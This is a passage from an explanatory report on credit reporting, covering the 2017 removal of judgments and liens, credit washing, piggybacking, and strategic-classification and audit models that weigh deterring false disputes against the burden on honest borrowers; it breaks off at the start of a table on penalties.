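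In 2015 the three nationwide credit bureaus settled with more than 30 state attorneys general, who had accused them of breaking the Fair Credit Reporting Act, including by attaching court records to the wrong people. From July 2017 a civil judgment (a court ruling that someone owes money) or a tax lien (a government claim on property for unpaid tax) could appear on a file only if the record included a name, an address and either a Social Security number or a date of birth. None of the judgments and only about half of the liens met the standard. The bureaus removed the remaining liens in April 2018.

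Fulford and Nagypál (2020), in *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, studied the change using the CFPB's sample of about five million credit files. They compared people who lost a record with people who had also had one since 2012 but did not lose it that quarter. Among people with scores of 700 or below, 11.8% had a judgment or lien. Losing it raised their chance of having a credit card by 2.3 percentage points, from 48.4%, and of having a car loan by 1.3 points, from 31.4%. Existing card limits rose by 7.9% and card debt by 14.7%. Another version of the paper puts the gains at only 1.2 points for cards and half a point for car loans, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is uncertain.

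Fulford and Nagypál compared states to find out who lost when the records disappeared. In some states 5% of people with low scores had a judgment or lien, and in others 35% did. The larger the share, the more lenders had learned from a clean file, and the more people with clean files lost when the records disappeared. Suppose that 30% of people with a judgment default on a new loan, compared with 10% of otherwise identical people without one. Once lenders can't tell them apart, they see an 11% risk of default for everyone in the 5% state and a 17% risk for everyone in the 35% state.

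The data matched this pattern. Among people who had never had a record, credit moved away from places and score bands where records had been common and towards those where they had been rare. As in Chile, the people harmed were those who resembled people whose records had disappeared. But borrowing fell in Chile, while here the estimates ruled out a large change in total credit.

Lenders also seem to have lost little accuracy. *Public records, credit scores, and credit performance* (Brennecke, Clarkberg and Kambara, 2019) compared people whose judgments or liens had been removed from their files with others in the same score band. Those with removed records defaulted more often on new loans, but the gap was about the same as before the removal. Other entries in their files may already have reflected most of the risk. Some of the deleted records also belonged to other people, so removing them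 would have made those scores more accurate and offset some of the accuracy lost by deleting correct records. The study followed borrowers for only nine months and used broad score bands, so it could have missed a small effect.

No one knows how many of the records deleted in 2017 were attached to the wrong person. The same is true of the records a bureau deletes when a furnisher doesn't answer a dispute.

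### Why credit washing differs from a legal deletion

Lenders know in advance which entries a legal deletion will remove, from which files and on what date, so they can adjust their scoring models and interest rates, as Chile's banks apparently did. With credit washing, they don't know who has had an entry removed or how many people have. The people who do it are also not typical of defaulters, since they were willing to lie or to pay someone.

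In an invented example, 1,000 borrowers look alike except that 200 have a true default on file. Of those 200, 30% will default again, while 10% of the other 800 will default. Then either a law deletes all 200 records or 40 of the 200 people get theirs washed.

| | Borrowers with a clean-looking file | Share of them who default | Share who default among those still marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 800 | 10.0% | 30% |
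| Legal deletion | 1,000 | 14.0% | Nobody still marked |
| 40 typical defaulters wash | 840 | 11.0% | 30% |
| The 40 washers are riskier (50% default) | 840 | 11.9% | 25% |
| The 40 washers are safer (10% default) | 840 | 10.0% | 35% |

Washing does less damage than a legal deletion in every case, because fewer records disappear. But lenders can plan for a 14% risk after a legal deletion, whereas with washing they keep charging for a 10% risk until the losses appear. Even then, an increase from 10% to 11% could just as easily come from a weaker economy.

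In the example, if the washers each had one piece of bad luck and are now safe, the lender loses nothing, but the 160 people who left their true records alone look riskier, at 35%. Nobody has measured whether washers are safer or riskier than other defaulters. Studies of legal deletions can't settle this, because a law removes the records of safe and risky defaulters alike.

Credit washing also gives people less reason to avoid a default, because it is always available and they can expect to erase the default later. Chile's law, by contrast, covered only debts already unpaid by the end of 2011, so people couldn't default afterwards to benefit from it. The estimates from Chile and from the 2017 removal leave out this effect.

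Neither kind of deletion can hide a loss from the lender that suffered it. Musto points out that the law restricts what bureaus report, but a lender may keep and use its own records. A successful false dispute can therefore mislead only other lenders.

### Piggybacking: adding good records instead of removing bad ones

People can also improve a credit file without disputing anything. A cardholder can name an authorised user, who may spend on the card but is not legally required to pay the bill. The account's history then also appears on that person's credit report. Parents use this to help their children build a credit history, and some businesses have sold places on strangers' cards, a practice known as piggybacking.

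*Credit Where None Is Due* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) explains why scoring firms couldn't ignore these accounts. Under the rules for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders who look at credit history must count a spouse's accounts on which the applicant is an authorised user. But card companies usually report all authorised users to the bureaus without saying which are spouses, so scoring firms can't tell which accounts the rules cover.

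Avery and colleagues also simulated how an added account would change scores on the Federal Reserve's own research scale, which runs from 0 to 100. People with a score of about six gained the most, roughly ten points. Musto, by contrast, found that a deletion did almost nothing for people at the bottom. Someone with many bad entries may therefore gain more from buying a good entry than from erasing a bad one. This evidence is limited because it comes from a simulation, which can't show how many people buy places on accounts or whether they repay what they later borrow.

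FICO at first planned to stop counting authorised-user accounts. Consumer Action's *FICO stops authorized users’ credit scores* pointed out that young people, new immigrants and spouses had benefited from them. Kiplinger's *No More Piggybacking on Dad's Credit* reported the change as a way to close a loophole that credit repair companies were exploiting. FICO later estimated that more than 50 million Americans were legitimate authorised users, and said its new formula could distinguish them from people who had paid to be added to an account.

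It is not clear how well that works. The personal finance blog Consumerism Commentary guessed that the formula relies on people who buy a place on an account never getting to use the card. If so, it would also catch a student whose parents add them to an account but don't let them use the card.

Checking the entry with its source wouldn't help either, because the card company would correctly confirm that the person is an authorised user. The entry is misleading only because of what a lender infers from it.

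### Thin files and the cost of noisy records

A filter that wrongly rejects authorised users does the most harm to people with little other history. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, summarising research by Laura Blattner of Stanford and Scott Nelson of the University of Chicago, explains that one or two small problems, such as a payment missed many years ago, can badly damage the score of someone with a thin file. Blattner and Nelson found that scores predict default less reliably for groups that lenders have historically underserved, mainly because their files contain too little information rather than because the scoring formula suits them badly. Using a model of the US mortgage market, they concluded that this difference in reliability was an important cause of inefficient and unequal lending.

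One late payment matters much more in a short credit record than in a long one. A person who has had a single card for a year has made 12 payments, so one late payment is 8% of their record. A person who has had five accounts for ten years has made 600, so one late payment is less than 0.2%. Real scoring models are more complicated, but it is still hard to assess someone from 12 payments.

The research does not isolate the harm from wrong entries. Much of the noise comes from accurate entries that do little to predict the future, and a dispute can't add a history that doesn't exist. The research does suggest that the same error harms a person with a thin file much more than a person with a long one. An honest person with a thin file therefore loses the most when a bureau rejects a valid dispute, and a dishonest person with a thin file has the most to gain from a false dispute.

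## Strategic classification: what theory predicts when people can alter their data

Lenders who know that some people wash their credit files, but not who, can protect themselves by setting stricter requirements for everyone. Strategic classification, a branch of computer science that borrows from game theory, studies what happens when people see a decision rule and change their data in response, and decision makers tighten the rule to compensate. Its results are mathematical, so they show what follows from assumptions about people, not how people behave.

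### The basic model

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, begin with school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so the number of books should help a school predict success. But once parents know that the school counts books, they can buy an attic full of unread ones. The model turns this into a game with three steps:

1. The keeper announces a rule for approving people.
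2. Each person finds the cheapest change to their data that would get them approved, and makes it if approval is worth more than the change costs.
3. The keeper applies the rule to the altered data. It expected these changes when it chose the rule, and it aimed to classify people correctly by their original data.

In this model the keeper also makes the decision, as a lender does with its own records.

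Suppose approval is worth 2 to a borrower and each point on a credit score costs 0.05 to fake. Borrowers will then fake up to 40 points to reach the lender's cutoff, assuming that those who would only break even also do so. Suppose also that good borrowers are those with a real score of at least 600. If the lender sets the cutoff at 600, everyone with a real score of 560 or more gets a loan. If it sets the cutoff at 640, only people with a real score of 600 or more get one, so the lender approves exactly the right people. But good borrowers with real scores below 640 must now fake points to get a loan. Someone at 610 spends 1.5 on an approval worth 2.

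The table assumes 1,000 applicants spread evenly between 500 and 700, half of them good borrowers.

| Line | Bad risks approved | Good borrowers rejected | Correct decisions | Good borrowers below the line | Cost of reaching the line, averaged over all good borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 0 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 620 | 100 | 0 | 90% | 100 | 0.1 |
| 640 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 200 | 0.4 |
| 660 | 0 | 100 | 90% | 300 | 0.9 |

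Finding the best line is easy here because there is only one score. Hardt and colleagues proved that a keeper can also come close to the best rule with many kinds of data if the cost of a change has a fairly simple form, such as the price of the extra books. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this for arbitrary costs.

### The cost to honest people

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden, shown in the last column of the table, as the average cost that qualified people would have to bear to get approved. The paper proves that any rule more accurate than the simple line at 600 also imposes a higher burden, assuming that looking like a better risk always has a cost and looking like a worse one has none. In the example, the same gain in accuracy also adds more burden as the line rises. Moving the line from 600 to 620 adds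 ten percentage points of accuracy and 0.1 of burden, and moving it from 620 to 640 adds another ten percentage points and 0.3 of burden.

Milli and colleagues argue that a keeper should often choose a point between the two extremes. Their example is an aid organisation after a disaster. People who need help can't afford expensive proof, but false claims use up money that others need.

The same trade-off applies when a company asks for more proof instead of a higher score. Comcast's demand for a notarised affidavit probably deterred some false claims of identity theft, but it also stopped Stefan Ingram's complaint.

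Easier gaming raises the burden even if nobody becomes less honest. If templates and language models cut the cost of faking a point from 0.05 to 0.02, people would find it worthwhile to fake up to 100 points, and the lender would have to raise the line to 700 to keep out every bad risk. All the good borrowers would then be below the line, and the average burden would rise from 0.4 to 1.0.

### Why the burden is unequal

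Raising the line puts a greater burden on people whose scores understate their reliability. Take two good borrowers with scores of 630 and 610. At a line of 620, the first already qualifies and the second must gain 10 points. At 640, they must gain 10 and 30 points, so the gap between them doubles. In 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. In their simulation, the gap in burden between the two groups grew as the lender raised its line. The scores and repayments were real, but the researchers had to assume how hard it is to raise a score.

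Some people can also change their data more easily than others. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, studied a keeper that must apply one rule to two groups that differ in this way. They showed that the keeper's best rule wrongly approves some people from the group that can change its data more easily, wrongly rejects some from the other group, or does both.

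In the example, suppose each added point costs group A 0.05 and group B 0.10, so people in B can add only 20 points. A line of 640 then classifies everyone in A correctly, and a line of 620 does the same for B.

| Line | Bad risks approved in A | Good borrowers rejected in B |
|---|---|---|
| 620 | Scores 580 to 600 | None |
| 630 | Scores 590 to 600 | Scores 600 to 610 |
| 640 | None | Scores 600 to 620 |

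With a cutoff of 620, the lender approves every good borrower in both groups, but those in B pay twice as much for each point they need to reach it. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) makes the general point that equal approval rates among qualified people don't guarantee similar burdens.

Hu and colleagues found cases in which paying part of the disadvantaged group's costs leaves both groups worse off. Suppose the lender has set the line at 620 because it particularly dislikes turning away good borrowers. A subsidy that cuts B's cost to 0.05 a point lets the lender move the line to 640 and make no mistakes. A good borrower in B with a score of 610 used to pay 1.0 and now pays 1.5, even with the subsidy. Good borrowers in A also pay more and the bad risks in A lose their loans, so only the lender gains.

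### Gaming, improvement and correction

The basic model treats every change as something to prevent, although lenders want some changes. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when a rule can reward real effort over gaming. In their classroom example, a student can cheat on the test, copy the homework, or study, which improves both the test and homework scores.

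Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to a student's test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If only the test counts, an hour of cheating earns 3 points and an hour of studying earns 2. If the two count equally, studying earns 4 points and cheating or copying earns 3. If studying added only 1 point to each, no weighting would make it the best choice, because the student could get the same marks from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, with 20 minutes left over. In general, the teacher divides what an hour of studying adds to each mark by what an hour of gaming adds to it. If the two ratios sum to at least 1, some weighting makes studying the best choice. The sum is 4/3 when studying adds 2 points to each mark and 2/3 when it adds 1.

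This suggests that a credit score is safer when it depends on many things that repaying debt improves at once. Someone who puts $89 a month towards a debt lowers the balance and avoids new late payments, while a credit repair company charging the same fee can only dispute entries already on the file. If one old collection entry outweighs everything else in the score, a false dispute may improve the score more for the same money.

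*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines a change as an improvement if it raises the outcome the keeper cares about, and as gaming if it raises only the prediction. Its example is an employer who favours programmers with many contributions to open-source software. This rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but gaming if good programmers simply tend to contribute more. Miller, Milli and Hardt proved that designing a rule that rewards improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes what. A lender faces the same problem with an old collection debt, because paying it off may make someone a safer borrower or may only make them look like one.

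*Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation* (Chen, Wang and Liu, 2020) divides data into what people can improve, what they can manipulate and what they can't change. It shows that if a rule gives any weight to data people can manipulate, almost everyone who changes their data will do so by manipulation, so only a rule that leaves such data out is safe. On a credit report, people can manipulate any entry that a bureau might delete after a false dispute. That includes late payments, which are too useful to leave out.

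None of these definitions accounts for wrong entries. The basic model assumes that the data are true until people change them. If a borrower gets a stranger's default removed from their file, their predicted chance of repaying rises even though they are no more likely to repay, so the correction is gaming by Miller and colleagues' definition. A keeper that applied the theory literally would discourage valid disputes along with false ones.

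### Does it help to hide the rule?

Companies often keep their rules secret to prevent gaming, as the credit bureaus did with their dispute codes. Hardt and colleagues doubted that this works for long, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. In Germany, volunteers donated their data to a project that tried to reconstruct SCHUFA's secret credit scoring formula.

With perfect secrecy, nobody in the example would know how to raise a score, so the lender could leave the line at 600 and make no mistakes. Problems arise when people know something about how to raise a score but not everything. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a keeper that guards against gaming with a stricter rule but also keeps that rule secret. The paper calls the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity.

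Suppose the lender's cutoff score is 640 but people believe it is 639. Everyone between 600 and 640 stops at 639 or stays where they are, and the lender rejects all 200 of them. This one-point error cuts the lender's accuracy from 100% to 80%. If people instead believe the cutoff is 641, only about five good borrowers decide it is too far away. Cautious people would therefore aim well above their best guess, which costs them more.

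Ghalme and colleagues simulated this with 20,222 loan requests from the lending website Prosper. Each simulated borrower saw a sample of other people's data and decisions, and used it to guess the lender's rule. Secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about nine percentage points when the samples were small, and still by about four when each borrower saw 4,096 examples. With small samples, about half of the qualified borrowers who would have been approved under a public rule were refused. The researchers also used the site's real social network to decide what each borrower could see. In one case, a woman whose contacts had nearly all been refused changed her data unnecessarily and lost a loan that her true data would have won her. Secrecy therefore does the most harm to honest people with few useful contacts. However, the gaming was only simulated, and the researchers used the website's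 own risk score to define a good borrower.

Secrecy can also lead to more mistakes when the keeper changes its rule repeatedly. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers people who can't see the current rule and respond to an average of past ones. Hiding the rule raised the worst-case limit on the keeper's mistakes, and raised it further when people gave more weight to older rules.

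A keeper can also reveal part of its rule, as US credit bureaus do when they list the key factors that lowered a score. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) models a keeper that announces several possible rules and privately uses one of them. In the model, people are cautious and change their data only if the change would satisfy every rule on the list. For any given rule, a longer list can only raise the burden on qualified people. But a keeper that chooses the rule and the list together usually does better with some ambiguity than with full disclosure or full secrecy.

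Vagueness about the line alone achieves little. If the lender says the line is somewhere between 600 and 640, cautious people treat it as 640. The same people then pay the same amounts as if the lender had announced 640, even if the real line is 600 and they needn't have paid anything.

### When people can only remove entries

A credit dispute mostly removes unfavourable entries and doesn't let people choose any score they like, so it is closer to the model in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020). In the paper's example, some applicants to American colleges take both admission tests, the SAT and the ACT, and report only the better result. The college can't distinguish them from applicants who took only one.

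Suppose a college wants to accept applicants with a high SAT score, whatever their ACT score, and applicants who took only the ACT and did well. It wants to reject applicants with a low SAT score and a high ACT score. But if it accepts applicants who report only a high ACT score, those with a low SAT score will leave out the SAT score. In the researchers' example, the college makes the fewest mistakes by rejecting everyone who reports only the ACT, including applicants who never took the SAT.

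If everyone had complete data, a college could reject any application with a blank. Lenders can't do this, because young people and recent immigrants have short files for innocent reasons. Krishnaswamy and colleagues therefore looked for rules under which removing an entry never helps the applicant. This requirement is severe for credit files. Since lenders can't tell an erased default from one that never happened, a rule that never rewards erasing them must ignore defaults altogether.

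Lenders can avoid part of this problem by counting good records instead of bad ones. Suppose a loan has 23 payments on time and one late. If the score deducts points for late payments, deleting the late one raises the score. If it only adds a point for each payment on time, the total is 23 whether or not the late one is deleted. One of the researchers' methods gives points for entries and never deducts them. Its drawback is that people with little history start with few points. The researchers consider some harm of this kind inevitable, because if an empty file were good enough, everyone could empty theirs.

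They tested their methods on credit data from four countries, using four facts about each applicant and removing 20% of the values at random to imitate data missing for innocent reasons. Half of the applicants were good risks, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The ordinary method in the table uses a separate formula for each combination of available facts.

| Data | Ordinary method, nobody hides anything | Ordinary method, people hide what hurts them | Method that removes the reward for hiding |
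|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.8% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| Germany | 63.1% | 50.8% | 63.9% |
| Poland | 67.0% | 51.1% | 65.9% |
| Taiwan | 66.5% | 59.0% | 64.8% |

When applicants hid data, the ordinary method did little better than guessing in three of the four countries, while protecting against hiding lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. A simpler remedy, filling each blank with the average value, did almost as well in Australia and Poland, where the average happened to count against the applicant. These tests are a worst case for credit reports because the simulated applicants could hide anything freely, whereas a false dispute takes effort and may fail.

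### Honest corrections are one-sided too

People who never lie also tend to dispute only the errors that hurt them, as the participants in the FTC's audit did. Suppose 100 people have credit files, and 20 of the files contain one error each. Ten of the errors lower a score by 20 points, and the other ten raise it by the same amount. Everyone harmed by an error disputes it and wins, and nobody else files a dispute. The last row adds ten successful false disputes by people with accurate files, each of which also raises a score by 20 points.

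| | Errors that harm people | Errors that help people | Total errors | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any disputes | 10 | 10 | 20 | Correct |
| After the honest disputes | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2 points too high |
| After ten false disputes as well | 0 | 20 | 20 | 4 points too high |

Honest disputes halve the number of errors, but every remaining error favours the person it describes. The files are more accurate, but a lender that relies on the average score will still lend slightly too much. If it raises its cutoff by two points to compensate, the 90 people with accurate files face a stricter standard because of errors in the other ten files.

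The ten false disputes add as many errors as the honest ones removed, but the lender is worse off than at the start because the errors no longer offset each other. The break-even formula in the first section doesn't capture this because it doesn't distinguish errors that help people from errors that hurt them. Only the keeper has a reason to look for errors in people's favour, and it must do so without waiting for a complaint.

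### Which assumptions are doubtful

The basic model assumes that everyone knows the rule, but American lenders don't publish their scoring formulas, and people learn about them gradually from advice websites and each other. Milli and colleagues suggest that a keeper could therefore start with the simple cutoff and raise it slowly as people learn to game it.

The keeper must also know what gaming costs. If a lender sets its line at 640 because it thinks each extra point costs a borrower 0.05, and the true cost is 0.10, it turns away 100 good borrowers with scores between 600 and 620. If the true cost is 0.04, it approves 50 bad risks. Hardt and colleagues used spam data from a Brazilian social network to test how much such mistakes matter. Their method beat a standard one even when they got the costs badly wrong and there was only a little gaming. Spammers have a clear commercial motive, though,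 while what deters people from lying on a dispute form includes fear of prosecution and conscience, which are harder to estimate.

The most doubtful assumption is that people always act when doing so would leave them better off. Milli and colleagues think this unlikely in practice, and Kleinberg and Raghavan left people's biases for later work. Many people in the FTC's follow-up study planned to stop disputing errors they still believed were real, and some people would not lie to a lender for any reward.

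The best line depends on how many people are willing to lie. Suppose only half of the people within reach of the line would fake points. At a line of 600, the lender approves 100 bad risks. At 640 it approves none, but it rejects the 100 good borrowers who won't fake. Both lines give the right decision 90% of the time, and at 640 all the mistakes hurt honest people. In this example, raising the line improves accuracy only if more than half of those within reach would fake, a share that can be estimated only through experiments with people.

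Most of these models also let the keeper adjust only the rule. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) point out in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* that when people can fake a useful fact, such a keeper can only give it less weight or ignore it, whereas real lenders can also check whether it is true.

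## Models with verification: when checking claims makes correction safe

Economists studied paying to check claims long before computer scientists studied gaming. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*, considered people whose wealth is private unless someone pays to verify it, and used this to explain why so many investments are simple debts. Suppose an investor funds a small firm but can't see its profits. If the contract promises a share of the profits, the owner is tempted to report a bad year every year, and the investor must pay for an inspection each time. If it promises a fixed sum, the investor needs to inspect only when the owner claims to be unable to pay. If one year in ten is bad and an inspection costs $1,000, the average cost falls from $1,000 a year to $100.

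Credit bureaus can likewise save effort by checking only claims that would help the person making them. But checking every such claim, as Townsend's investor does with claims of hardship, would still be a lot of work, since Equifax and TransUnion each handled more than 36 million disputed entries in 2021. Researchers therefore later modeled how few checks are enough to keep people honest.

### Random checks on a limited budget

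*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) studies an agency that scores people by combining its own records with what they report about themselves. For example, an agency that allocates housing to homeless people may combine welfare records with their answers about drug use. In the model, the agency can audit a limited number of reports, and an audit always reveals the truth. Anyone caught lying loses the benefit and pays a fine.

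An agency that can't audit must ignore self-reported answers, or some people will have a reason to lie. If it can audit, it can use those answers. If the benefit is worth 1, the fine is c and the chance of an audit is p, a liar gains 1 − (1 + c)p on average, which falls to zero when p reaches 1/(1 + c).

| Fine, as a multiple of the benefit | Chance of an audit that makes lying pointless |
|---|---|
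| No fine | 100% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |

The agency should not audit people whose official records already guarantee them the benefit, since they had no reason to lie. If everyone above a fixed score gets the benefit, the best policy is to audit all the remaining successful reports with equal probability, because liars would switch to any kind of lie the agency checked less often. The exception is a report the agency knows to be impossible, which it should always audit. When the benefit is scarce, auditing the winners with equal probability is not always the best policy, but it can still deter lying. If an agency has ten flats, five audits and a fine equal to the value of a flat, each winner faces a 50% chance of an audit, and nobody gains by lying.

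A fixed audit budget becomes less effective as claims increase. With 1,000 suspicious reports and 200 audits, each report has a 20% chance of an audit, so a fine of four times the benefit is enough to cancel the average gain from lying. If templates and language models double the number of reports to 2,000, the chance falls to 10%, and a liar gains half the benefit on average. Each additional liar also makes lying safer for the others. The model probably overstates how many people would lie, because it assumes that only the risk of an audit holds them back. Estornell and colleagues also proved that calculating whether any audit policy would make everyone honest can be very hard, even with two applicants, although simulations can often give a good estimate.

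### Steering people from lying to improvement

An audit that stops someone from lying may leave them without a loan or persuade them to pay off a debt. *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added the second possibility. Recourse is a way for a person to reverse a decision, and in this model it always involves a real change, so it is a form of improvement.

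If approval is worth the same to everyone, a person prefers improving to lying when the chance of an audit is at least the cost of improving divided by the sum of the approval's value and the fine for lying. For example, if approval is worth $2,000 and the fine is $1,000, someone who can qualify by spending $600 will improve if the chance of an audit is at least 20%, while someone who needs to spend $1,500 will improve only if it is at least 50%.

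The best policy is again to audit every successful application with the same probability, both for a lender that wants profit and for an agency that wants as many people as possible to improve. Neither needs to know what improvement costs. Their interests coincide because people who improve repay their loans and liars tend not to.

The lender can also spend part of its audit budget on subsidizing improvement, for example through financial education. Suppose it can afford nine audits, and spending the price of b audits on a subsidy divides the cost of improvement by 1 + b. Giving up four audits leaves five and cuts the cost of improvement to a fifth. The paper's measure of success is the number of audits divided by the cost of improvement, which rises from 9 to 25 if the original cost is 1. A subsidy is worthwhile if it cuts the cost of improvement by a larger percentage than it cuts the audit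 budget.

People pay the most in fines when the audit budget is moderate, because a lender with few audits catches few liars and frequent audits leave few people lying. Estornell, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in simulations based on four datasets on income, law students and loans. A lender that kept the fines as revenue might therefore prefer to check too little. In their model, though, the lender only wants to make good loans, and its audits never accuse an honest person.

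### Checks as a price on each fake entry

In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, the lender decides how often to check each type of entry. Each entry that people can fake has a probability of detection, p. Someone the lender catches loses Δ, which includes the approval they would otherwise have won and any penalty. A person considering faking an entry therefore adds p × Δ to the cost of faking it.

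In the paper's example, an applicant falls just short of an approval worth 1. The least costly honest way to qualify is to earn a credential, which costs 0.6. Raising their real income would cost 0.8. Faking a higher income costs 0.3, and overstating their assets costs 0.2. An applicant whom the lender catches loses the approval and incurs a penalty of 1, for a total loss of Δ = 2.

| Way to reach the line | Cost without checks | Price when p = 0.05 | Price when p = 0.4 |
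|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fake income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Fake assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The applicant fakes assets when the lender checks 5% of entries, because faking is then the cheapest option, but earns the credential when the lender checks 40%.

The lender can check fewer than 40%. The paper uses "rent" for the amount a person saves by faking a feature instead of improving it, which here is 0.3 for income and 0.4 for assets. Faking stops when p × Δ is at least as large as the rent, where p is the probability that a fake is detected. With Δ = 2, the lender must detect at least 15% of fake incomes and 20% of fake assets. It has to check both, because if it checked only assets, applicants would fake their income instead.

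Checks do not always lead applicants to improve. If earning the credential and raising real income each cost 1.5, both would cost more than the approval is worth, and the only honest option would be to give up. The rent would then be 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for fake assets and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for fake income. The lender would have to detect 40% of fake assets and 35% of fake income, and the applicant would then give up rather than improve. People with an accurate recent default are often in this position, since they can't honestly remove it and may have to wait years for it to drop off their file.

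Under these models, how easily people can game a fact depends partly on the institution that uses it. An applicant might fake their assets at a lender that seldom checks and earn the credential at one that often does, although each costs the same at both. A lender that checks can therefore keep using a fact that some people could fake, which may help honest applicants. Suppose 400 of 1,000 applicants are good risks, and the only useful evidence is a statement that anyone can fake. Without checks, everyone makes the statement. If a bad loan loses as much as a good one earns, lending to everyone loses money, so the lender refuses them all. If it runs enough accurate checks to stop the faking, it can lend to all 400 good risks.

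The example assumes that people know how often the lender checks. If the lender keeps the rate secret and applicants believe that it checks 5% of entries when it checks 40%, the checks won't deter them from faking their assets. Many will be caught, lose their loan and pay a penalty.

### Why some gaming remains

A lender that chooses its checks sensibly may still leave some people gaming, because stopping them can cost more than it saves. People differ in how much they lose if caught, and Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that checking everyone at the same rate deters those with the most to lose first.

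Suppose 1,000 people would each gain 0.4 by faking. If caught, 500 would lose 4, 300 would lose 2, and 200 would lose 1. To deter these groups, the lender must detect 10%, 20% and 40% of fakes respectively. Assume the lender gains $100 for each person it deters and pays $1,200 for each percentage point of detection.

| Detection rate | People who stop faking | Benefit | Cost of checks | Net benefit |
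|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | $50,000 | $12,000 | $38,000 |
| 20% | 800 | $80,000 | $24,000 | $56,000 |
| 40% | 1,000 | $100,000 | $48,000 | $52,000 |

The lender does best at a checking rate of 20%, although 200 people still fake their entries. It catches 40 of them, and 20% would remain the best rate even if each catch were also worth $100. A keeper that still finds some false claims may therefore be checking the right amount.

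The people who continue are those with the least to lose. In credit reporting, they might include someone whose file is already so poor that another rejection hardly matters, or a company that can't pay its fines. Even a court judgment cost the Massachusetts telemarketers little money.

### Why more checking can do harm

Tougher enforcement is easy to defend if checks never make mistakes. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses the example of Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for people who report less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency can't verify every claim, so it must choose which ones to audit and how often. The paper assumes that when people would do equally well by lying or being honest, they do whatever is worst for the agency. Even so, it proves that harsher penalties and cheaper audits can only help the agency and the public.

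The penalty can be modest when the gain is small. In the paper's example, Virginia makes a driver who evades a toll pay the toll plus a fee of up to $100. If the state charges the full fee, evading a $10 toll loses money on average once the state catches more than one evader in 11.

The conclusion about tougher enforcement changes when checks can accuse honest people. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's version, a check sometimes mistakes a good applicant for a faker, and that applicant suffers the same loss as a faker who is caught. The table applies their formula to invented numbers. Of 1,000 applicants, half are good risks and half are bad risks who can qualify only by faking. Approval is worth 1, faking costs 0.4, and anyone accused of faking loses 6. The lender wrongly accuses honest applicants at a fifth of the rate at which it detects fakes.

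| Detection rate | Bad risks approved | Honest applicants accused | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 0 | 50% |
| 5% | 475 | 5 | 52% |
| 10% | 0 | 10 | 99% |
| 50% | 0 | 50 | 95% |
| 90% | 0 | None, because they no longer apply | 50% |

At a 10% checking rate, the expected loss from faking is 0.6, which cancels the profit, so all the bad risks stop faking. Checking more often only leads to more honest people being accused. At 90%, an honest applicant has an 18% chance of losing 6, and the expected loss of 1.08 is more than the approval is worth. All the good risks stay away, and the lender makes as many mistakes as it did with no checks.

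The accuracy peak is sharp because all the bad risks in the example have the same costs. If their costs varied, the peak would be lower and flatter, but the best rate would still normally be below the maximum. The keeper should aim for the lowest rate that stops most gaming, which is hard to find without knowing how many people would game and what it would cost them.

### Severe penalties or frequent checks

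Because people respond to p × Δ, a lender can deter them equally well by checking often and punishing lightly or by checking rarely and punishing severely. If the rent is 0.8, a 40% detection rate with a loss of 2 works as well as a 10% rate with a loss of 8. The second policy saves the lender money because it requires a quarter as many checks. The lender also wrongly rejects fewer good customers.

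For the 500 honest applicants in the example above, the first policy leads to 40 false accusations with a loss of 2 each, and the second leads to 10 with a loss of 8 each. The total loss is 80 either way. But a loss of 8 may be much more than four times as bad as a loss of 2 if it means losing a home instead of paying a higher interest rate. If harm grows with the square of the loss, the second policy causes four times as much total harm as the first.

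Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that, in their model, a company that doesn't bear this harm will choose the most severe penalty the law allows and check as little as possible. They also show that a planner who counted the harm would usually choose a lighter penalty and more checks. If harm grows with the square of the loss, the planner's penalty doesn't depend on how much people gain from faking, so when faking becomes more profitable, the planner should increase only detection.

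The model leaves out appeals, which could change the comparison. A severe penalty does less harm if a wrongly accused person can quickly prove their innocence. An appeal probably changes little if it goes back to staff who have 30 seconds for each case. Credit bureaus can't fine anyone, but they can make a similar choice. A bureau that discards a suspicious letter without replying saves the cost of an investigation, but if its suspicion is wrong, it harms someone with a real error in their file.

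### What it would take to deter a false dispute

The same reasoning shows how large a penalty must be to deter a false dispute. Suppose someone pays a credit repair company $100 to dispute an accurate default. The dispute has a 30% chance of success, and removing the default would save them $2,000 in interest. The expected gain is $600, or $500 after the fee. To deter a client who cares only about money, the expected penalty must reach $500.

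| Share of false disputes that lead to a penalty | Penalty needed |
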